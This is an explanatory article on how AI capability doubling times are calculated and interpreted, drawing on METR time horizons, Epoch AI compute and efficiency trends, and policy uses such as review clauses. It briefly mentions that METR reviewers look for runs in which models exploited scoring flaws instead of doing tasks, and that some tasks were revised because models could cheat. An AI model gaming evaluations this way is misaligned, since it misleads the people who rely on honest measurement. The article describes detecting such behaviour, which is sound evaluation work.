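# What it means for AI capability to double, and how policy should use the claim

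## What does it mean to say that AI capability has doubled?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, and people who follow the field often express the pace as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double if it grows by a constant percentage. Commonly quoted figures for AI range from about three and a half to seven months. Researchers calculate them from different quantities, including the computing power used to train a model, models' test scores, and the length of the tasks models can finish. News stories and policy articles often present these figures as statements about "capability" in general. Such statements matter to lawmakers because a rule written for this year's models may suit next year's badly.

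A prominent example comes from Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In spring 2026 he predicted in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy would be the most important issue of the 2028 US presidential election. He wrote that two studies had independently found that the capabilities of the leading models had been doubling about every four months since 2024, and that the rate was accelerating. Even at a steady rate, he wrote, the best models at the time of the election would be 250 times more capable than those available when he was writing. He then discussed job losses, misuse and surveillance, and proposed that the government should be able to test advanced models for safety before their release.

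The leading models in this claim are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. McGuire was therefore comparing the best models of 2026 with the best models of 2028, which will be different systems.

### The arithmetic behind "250 times"

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it doubles every T months, then t months contain t/T doublings, and

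growth factor = 2^(t/T)

The same relation gives the doubling time when the growth factor is known:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For example, the environmental data site Globaia reports that AI computing power grows five-fold a year. Since ln 5 is about 1.609, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months.

McGuire's figure is eight doublings. Two multiplied by itself eight times is 256, and eight doublings of four months each take 32 months. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, because the doubling time sits in the exponent:

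| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in 32 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 10-fold | about 470-fold |
| 3.8 months | about 9-fold | about 340-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 256-fold |
| 7 months | about 3.3-fold | about 24-fold |

Shortening the doubling time by 10%, from 4 months to 3.6, nearly doubles the answer, while lengthening it from 4 months to 7 cuts the answer by more than 90%.

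The multiple also depends on the starting date. Thirty-two months before the November 2028 election is March 2026, but McGuire's article is slightly later. It cites a news report of 7 April 2026, and a blog post, Another Think Coming's *MyNotes:Doubling Growth #ai* (2026), quoted it on 4 June. That leaves 29 to 31 months until the election. Doubling every four months over that period gives growth of between 150-fold and 215-fold, and reaching 250-fold takes a doubling every 3.7 to 3.9 months. This discrepancy is small and well within the uncertainty of the measurements, but the multiple shrinks as the election approaches. In early December 2026, with 23 months to go, the same rate gives about 54-fold growth over that month's models.

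### What the two studies measured

The first of the two studies McGuire links to is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report from the research group MIT FutureTech. Mertens and colleagues had AI models attempt more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience in each job estimated how long the task takes a human and rated the model's output from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. The researchers then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to task length and model release date. At any fixed success rate, the length of task that frontier models could handle doubled every 3.8 months between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

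The second link goes to AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, an explainer on research by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to finish the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. It found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. AI Digest gives a doubling time of four months for 2024 and 2025, but warns that an estimate from a single year's data is less robust.

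So the two sources rest on separate data, as McGuire wrote, and they agree closely on the rate. Later evidence also supports that rate. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which covers events up to October 2026, still gives a doubling every four months. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 gave a doubling time of about 129 days for the period after 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Even within that interval, growth over 32 months could range from roughly 70-fold to 660-fold.

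The claim that the rate "is accelerating" has less support. AI Digest describes a step from a doubling time of seven months to one of four, and says that progress might slow down or speed up from there. Mertens and colleagues fitted one constant rate to their whole period. They treat its continuation as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and progress in hardware and algorithms may all slow. Neither source reports that the four-month doubling time has been getting shorter.

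The bigger difficulty is the word "capabilities". Both studies measured the length of tasks at a fixed success rate, and the forecast is more specific when stated in that unit. In early 2026 the longest time horizon that METR had measured was about 12 hours, after a correction from 14.5 that Metavert describes. Multiplying that by 250 gives 3,000 hours, or 18 months of full-time work at AI Digest's figure of 167 hours a month. The forecast then means that by the 2028 election the best models will succeed half of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 18 months. That would be an enormous change, and one could check it, at least in principle, which is hard to say of "250 times more capable".

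Even this unit may stop being meaningful before the forecast period ends. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, the Substack writer foxphilip doubts that time horizons have a clear meaning beyond about a year. People might be able to split any very large problem into pieces that each take a year or less. If so, a model that can handle year-long tasks in a field could already solve whatever a human can solve in that field, and a longer time horizon might add little.

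### Why "twice as capable" needs a unit

Whether it makes sense to call one thing twice as large as another depends on the scale. Hours form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, since zero hours means no time at all. An eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour task, and this is also true in minutes (480 and 240).

Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which one can compare differences but not ratios. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but that doesn't make 20 degrees twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, these three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. The two steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each, but 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The ratio changes because it depends on where each scale puts its zero, which for Celsius is the freezing point of water.

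Capability in general has no agreed zero or unit, so a ratio of two capabilities has no meaning until someone picks a quantity to represent capability. Different choices can give very different answers about the same models, as the survey by Mertens and colleagues shows within a single set of data. Over the five quarters they studied, task length doubled every 3.8 months, which adds up to roughly a fifteen-fold increase. Over the same period, the success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to about 65%, and the failure rate was on course to halve only every 2.4 to 3.2 years.

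Both descriptions are correct. They differ because the chance of success in this survey falls only gently as tasks get longer. Making a task ten times as long lowers it from 60% to about 52%. When newer models do a little better at every length, the whole curve moves up slightly, and because it is so flat, the point where it crosses 50% moves to much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues point out that if the curve were almost flat, a shift that made hardly any more work automatable would produce an extremely short doubling time. For this reason, although their study is one of the two behind "250 times more capable", they prefer to report the change in success rates. On that basis, they project that by 2029 models will succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time, at a minimally sufficient standard of quality.

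Doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, according to METR's (2026) note on the metric's limitations. If a better model needs human help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and each take more work to fix, so human labour falls by less than half. Some tasks are also worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% time horizon is a poor guide to performance on those tasks.

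Even so, the unit can be lost when others repeat the figure. Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) opened by reporting that models' "abilities are doubling every seven months", and explained afterwards that the researchers had used tasks of different lengths. It then compared this with Moore's law, the observation that chips double in power about every two years. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which anyone can count. By contrast, 80,000 Hours states the full unit, the length of coding, machine-learning engineering and cybersecurity tasks that models can successfully complete. Readers can also see from this wording which kinds of work the figure leaves out.

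A doubling in the speed of progress is different from a doubling in capability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for research that AI itself has accelerated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as met when the company observes or expects overall progress to run twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. This kind of claim does not need a ratio scale. A room that warms by two degrees an hour is warming twice as fast as one that warms by one degree an hour, whether the degrees are Celsius or Fahrenheit, even though a doubled reading on either scale does not mean the room is twice as hot. If a quantity doubles every four months, progress at twice the speed would make it double every two months.

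### Three families of claim

Most doubling claims about AI belong to one of three families:

- Claims about inputs concern what developers put into a model, above all its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that they use to train it.
- Claims about benchmark scores concern results on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI models, or on an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI.
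- Claims about task length concern the human time of the tasks that models can complete at a stated success rate, and McGuire's "250 times" is one of these.

Arithmetic operations and hours both have a true zero, so a doubling of either is well defined, whatever its practical value. Doubling is harder to apply to benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated, the simplest trend it fitted was a straight line, in which the score gains the same number of points in every period. A score that rises this way does not have a constant doubling time, even if progress is fast and steady.

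### Why lawmakers might want a doubling time

Legislators have long had ways to keep a rule from staying in force after the facts behind it have changed. A review clause requires an authority to re-examine a rule by a set date or after a specified event. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Both usually require someone to choose a date, and a doubling time seems to offer a principled way to choose it. If a rule stops being suitable once some quantity has grown by a certain factor, the formula above converts that factor into a number of months. But the result applies only to that quantity. Suppose a legislature wants a review each time AI has become "twice as good". If that means a doubling of the task lengths that Mertens and colleagues report, reviews are due every 3.8 months. If it means a halving of the failure rates in the same survey, the first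 review is due after 2.4 to 3.2 years.

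## How fast are computing power and training efficiency growing, and what does a doubling of them buy?

Claims about inputs rest on things people can count, at least in principle: arithmetic operations, chips and dollars. These inputs double at very different rates. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, and most appear on its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026). The last row gives Epoch researcher Anson Ho's personal best guess for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when newer training methods need less compute for the same performance.

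| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold (4 to 6) | 5.2 months (4.6 to 6.0) | since 2020 |
| AI computing capacity worldwide | 3.3-fold | 7 months | since 2022 |
| New capacity added per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold (1.36 to 1.66) | 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3) | 2023 to 2025 |
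| Algorithmic efficiency | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months (2.1 to 12) | guess of early 2026 |

The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals, except for efficiency, where Ho gives an 80% range.

### Training compute, and why the headline figure changed

Developers often don't publish the training compute of their models, so researchers have to estimate it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) used two methods. Where a paper described a model in enough detail, it counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation rate, usually 33%. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, the first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gives 0.0058 (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing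 at 10^15 operations per second).

OpenAI estimated that computing power doubled every 3.4 months in the period from 2012. It aimed for its estimates to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend that covered a 300,000-fold increase. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same, because the ratios between the estimates would not change.

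Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated OpenAI's analysis with 123 systems instead of 15. They found that training compute doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022, compared with about every 20 months before 2010.

Much of the difference from OpenAI's figure comes from the period covered. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years from AlexNet to the game-playing system AlphaZero (December 2017), they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 6.2. Extending the period to February 2022 lengthened the estimate to 5.7 months.

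The choice of models can also explain it, and Sevilla and colleagues lean towards this explanation. From late 2015, a few large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others used. A single trend line through all models gets steeper if these larger models appear only near its end. Measured separately, training compute doubled every 9.9 months in the large-scale group and every 5.7 months in the regular-scale group. But the large-scale group had only 16 models, and the researchers first picked them out by eye and then set a cut-off to match. They say they aren't confident in the distinction.

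Comparing only the largest models suggests even slower growth. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who noted that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. He put the doubling time after 2018 at more than two years. Within one decade, defensible choices of dates and models therefore gave doubling times from about three months to more than two years.

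Epoch AI has since extended the data. It estimates that the computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% confidence interval: 3.7 to 4.6), doubling every 5.9 months. The estimate for the last 27 months of that period was similar, at 4.4-fold a year, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, which means a doubling time of anywhere from 3.4 to about 20 months. With an interval that wide, those 27 months of data could hardly show whether the trend had changed.

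The current figure of 5.2 months covers only frontier language models. It doesn't depend much on how the frontier is defined, since Epoch AI found similar slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15 models. Secrecy is a bigger problem. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little to work from beyond Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and it estimated between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute). The top of that range is nine times the bottom, or more than three doublings. Errors like this add far more uncertainty to the estimate for any one model than to the trend, unless they grow or shrink systematically over time.

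### Chips and what they cost

Training compute describes a single training run, while capacity measures add up all the AI chips in the world, whatever they are used for. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sells and converts them into the equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip. The sales figures are moderately uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's central estimate for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips is 422,000 sold in the last quarter of 2023, with a range of 356,000 to 501,000.

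In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson describes the seven-month figure in the table as a trend fitted to quarterly sales, so it appears to track new chips, as the nine-month figure does, rather than all existing capacity. If so, the two figures differ mainly in the period they cover. The seven-month trend includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about six-fold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The nine-month trend starts in 2024. Bogaart and colleagues mention some signs of a further slowdown since then, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

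When growth in chip sales slows, growth in the total stock of chips slows later. Suppose that sales are 1 unit in the first year and 6 in the second, and then grow 2.5-fold a year, to 15 and 37.5. If no chips wear out, the total stock is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units. Its annual growth falls from 7-fold to 3.1-fold to 2.7-fold, and approaches 2.5-fold only later. For a few years after a boom, total capacity therefore grows faster than the amount added each year.

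Training compute has grown faster than either, partly because the leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, a doubling every 5.9 months. Developers have also lengthened frontier training runs, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

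Chips themselves improve much more slowly. Epoch AI measured performance per dollar across 24 types of chip by adding up the performance of all units sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The resulting doubling time was 1.7 years, but progress was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The measure also uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach, partly because of memory limits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

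According to Epoch AI, the cost of training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in how much computing power a dollar buys gives 5.2-fold, very close to the five-fold annual growth in training compute. The periods don't match exactly, but the figures imply that about three-quarters of the doublings came from spending more money and the rest from better chips.

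### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have to infer efficiency from how much compute different models needed to perform equally well. One approach is to pick a level of performance and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it fell. Another is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, performance and release date. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, used prices instead. It divided the fall in the price of running open models by the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remaining threefold yearly improvement to algorithms.

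*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree closely, with efficiency doubling every 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the six-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the 7.5-month figure is derived from prices.

Other estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted a separate line for each level of performance, averaged the slopes with subjective weights, and found a doubling every two months.

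In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviewed estimates of how fast training efficiency is growing. Counting their error bars, they ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Small samples are a large part of the problem. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply a 244-million-fold gain in a year. The statistical models also have problems. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and he accepts that this may have badly distorted its result.

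Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different methods and individual cases both support that estimate. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with the same amount of training compute, which implies a twofold to fivefold gain a year. He suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

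### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency, so models with the same effective compute should perform equally well even if they were trained with different methods. Some developers have used it to decide when to repeat their safety evaluations.

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. A year later it trains another with five times as much, using methods that are three times as efficient. The new model has used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but matching it with the old methods would have taken 15 × 10^26. Effective compute has grown 15-fold:

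doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 3.1 months

One can reach the same answer from the separate doubling times, because the numbers of doublings per month add up:

1/5.2 + 1/7.6 ≈ 1/3.1

Better chips don't enter as a third factor, because training compute already includes them.

If training efficiency grows ten-fold a year, which is Ho's best guess, rather than three-fold, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and doubles every 2.1 months. Across his whole range for efficiency growth, the doubling time runs from 1.5 to 3.6 months. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the efficiency estimate.

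Another problem is that the multiplication assumes a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In experiments Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If many innovations behave like this, part of the measured growth in efficiency happened only because developers were training larger models, and efficiency growth would slow if compute stopped growing. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated them near the frontier.

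### Why twice the compute is not twice the capability

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their average prediction error tends to fall smoothly as training compute rises. A common description of this pattern, called a scaling law, is a power law:

prediction error = k × (training compute)^(−0.05)

Here k is a constant, and the exponent of 0.05 is illustrative. Doubling compute multiplies the error by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, which cuts it by about 3.4%. A five-fold increase in compute, roughly a year's growth, cuts the error by 7.7%. Halving the error takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. At 5.2 months per doubling, that would take almost nine years.

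A doubling can make a model more than 3.4% more useful, because that figure is the fall in average error over all the text, much of which is either easy to predict or impossible to predict. Whether a proof or a program works may depend on a few difficult words, which hardly affect the average. Training compute at the frontier has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. With unchanged methods, this scaling law implies that such growth would reduce error by only 37%, yet over the same period models learned to complete software tasks that take people hours.

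Under the law, each doubling of compute reduces the error by the same percentage, whether from 100 to 200 units or from 1,000 to 2,000. Ho suggests that the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon may both rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. If so, each doubling of effective compute would add a fixed number of points to the index and multiply the time horizon by a fixed factor.

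Dividing yearly capability gains by yearly doublings of effective compute gives a rough estimate of the gain per doubling. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it doubles 3.9 times. The best index score has been rising by 14 points a year and task length has been doubling about every four months, so each doubling of effective compute has coincided with a gain of about 3.6 points and with tasks becoming about 1.7 times as long. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, the figures drop to 2.5 points and 1.4 times. None of this shows that compute alone caused the gains. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

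### Growth that training compute misses

Until 2025, each main GPT model took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was a better product. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. An important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers have used it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying.

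Post-training can bring large gains while adding little to total compute. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training run's compute, making it ten times as large raises the total by only 9%. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought the equivalent of a ten-fold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to calculate a reliable trend. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that overall progress will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of compute spending, because further increases will then cost much more.

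Legal thresholds based on training compute don't count inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers. But Epoch AI estimates that inference took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, and a model that can reason for longer or make several attempts may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

The world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At those rates, the capacity to run agents doubles every 5.4 months and computing capacity every 8.7 months. The rates differ because running a model depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

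Prices have fallen even faster than computing power and training efficiency have grown. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, halving every 3.2 months. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year, even if the largest training run gets no larger.

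## How is the doubling time for task length measured?

Task length describes what AI models can do, unlike computing power and prices. METR times people on a set of tasks and runs each model on the same tasks many times. It then fits a curve to each model's results to get that model's time horizon, and another to the trend in time horizons across models to get the doubling time.

### Timing the tasks

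METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. They come from HCAST, a set of software tasks; RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems; and some very short tasks that METR wrote. Each has self-contained instructions and a program that scores the result, so every attempt counts as either a success or a failure.

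To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

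METR estimates how long a task takes humans by discarding failed attempts and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after six, the estimate is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. The measured times come from contractors who had never seen the project before, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

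### From success rates to a horizon

Each model then attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. It works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages how it uses them. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and METR rescores those runs where necessary. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

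METR summarises the results with a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If p is the chance of success on a task with human time t, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A 75% chance, for example, means odds of 3 to 1. The number α moves the whole curve towards longer tasks, and β sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. At 50% success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, while at 80% the odds are 4. Solving for t gives the two horizons that METR publishes:

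50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% time horizon = 2^((α − ln 4)/β)

Here is an example with invented success rates for two models released a year apart:

| Human time of task | Model A | Model B, 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 63% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 37% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 16% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 25% |

Model B's odds of success are 9, 3, 1 and 1/3, so they fall to a third each time task length quadruples. Real results are less regular, so the software fits the closest curve. Model B's 50% horizon is four hours. Model A's success rates at 15 minutes and one hour are equally far above and below 50%, so its horizon is halfway between those lengths on a logarithmic scale, at 30 minutes. The second formula gives 80% horizons of about 42 minutes for model B and 5 minutes for model A.

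### From horizons to a doubling time

In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per month or per day, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. An increase from 30 minutes to four hours in 12 months is eight-fold, or three doublings, so the doubling time is four months. Both models have the same β, so the 80% horizons also grew eight-fold and give the same doubling time.

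With more than two models, the points will not all lie on the line. Suppose a third model came out exactly halfway between A and B and had a horizon of two hours. The line through A and B is at about 85 minutes on that date. Adding the third model moves the best-fitting line up slightly but leaves its slope the same. The earliest and latest models affect the slope most, and models in the middle of the period affect it little.

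Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first stage of the method estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it does not force growth to be exponential. They do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

### What a four-hour horizon means

The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would need, and they describe how difficult the task is. People often take them to be how long an AI model can work unattended, a reading METR rejects. A model that completes a four-hour task usually does so several times faster than a person, partly because it often writes the code in one go and has less to look up. A model could also run for days on work that has a short horizon. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where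 each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

The 50% success rate reflects both differences between tasks of similar length and inconsistent results on the same task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and found that it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

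This pattern limits how much information repeated runs add. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that a model would get the same result in all of its runs on about 60% of tasks if the runs were independent and the fitted success rates were right. The actual figure is 83%. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks, and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks METR has near that length.

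### How the estimate has moved

METR's first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. By February 2026 METR had replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat on the task. The announcement by METR gives these doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals where METR reported them:

| Models released | First suite (TH1) | Second suite (TH1.1) |
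|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days (stitched) |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had tested on TH1. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some very old ones would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others were far from the frontier even when they were new. The stitched figure joins the new estimates to the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The two long-run figures therefore agree partly because both trends start from the same three points.

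Changing the task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR attributes this to changes at both ends of the period. Its task-length estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Estimated growth from the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 therefore rose from 54-fold (5.4 to 289 minutes) to 91-fold (3.5 to 320 minutes). The models were the same, so the difference comes entirely from how METR measured them. METR found that its move to new evaluation software explained relatively little of the change. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

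The new figure of 131 days lies inside the old interval, but the change could still be more than noise. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs. The intervals therefore estimate how much the figure might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the old and new suites share most of their tasks.

The starting year affects the doubling time more than the choice of task suite does. On TH1.1, moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. A doubling time of 196 days means the horizon grows 3.6-fold a year, 131 days means 6.9-fold, and 89 days means about 17-fold.

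Estimates over very short periods are even less stable. In August 2025, the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. METR's later figure of 109 days, also on the first suite, covers both years and is shorter than both earlier estimates. It includes models released after August, such as Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about twice GPT-5's.

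### Longer tasks and the November 2026 update

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the other 26. The extra tasks still made the results more precise. The top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

But the new suite soon became too easy to measure the best models precisely. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she did not take the specific number literally. When a model solves nearly every task in a suite, its results can show that its horizon is long, but little about how long. In May 2026, when METR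 added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology publication The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

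A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is an acceleration compared with the 131 days that METR found for the period since 2023, but not compared with the 89 days it found for the period since 2024. A change of tasks could explain a difference of this size, since the previous change moved the estimate by 34 days.

The working-week horizon is a rough check on the earlier trends. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in late 2025. After a year of growth, that would reach about 19 hours at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours at 131 days, and 92 hours at 89 days. A 40-hour working week is closest to the 37-hour figure. It supports the 131-day doubling time only modestly, because the two measurements come from different task suites and the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours.

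Cotra's forecast shows why the choice of period matters. In January 2026 she noted that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up recently, she raised her central forecast to 24 hours and gave about a 20% chance of more than 40 hours.

### The 80% horizon

For many uses, a model that fails half of the time isn't good enough, so METR also publishes the much shorter task length at which it predicts 80% success. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. By the formulas above, GPT-5's odds of success fell by a factor of about 1.76 each time the task length doubled, compared with 1.73 in the invented example.

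The 80% horizon is a less independent check on the 50% horizon than it seems, because both are read from the same logistic curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, α and β, and all the data affects both. METR explains that if a model gets better at tasks so long that it rarely completes them, the fitted curve can become flatter, which may lower the model's 80% horizon even though it has not become worse at any task.

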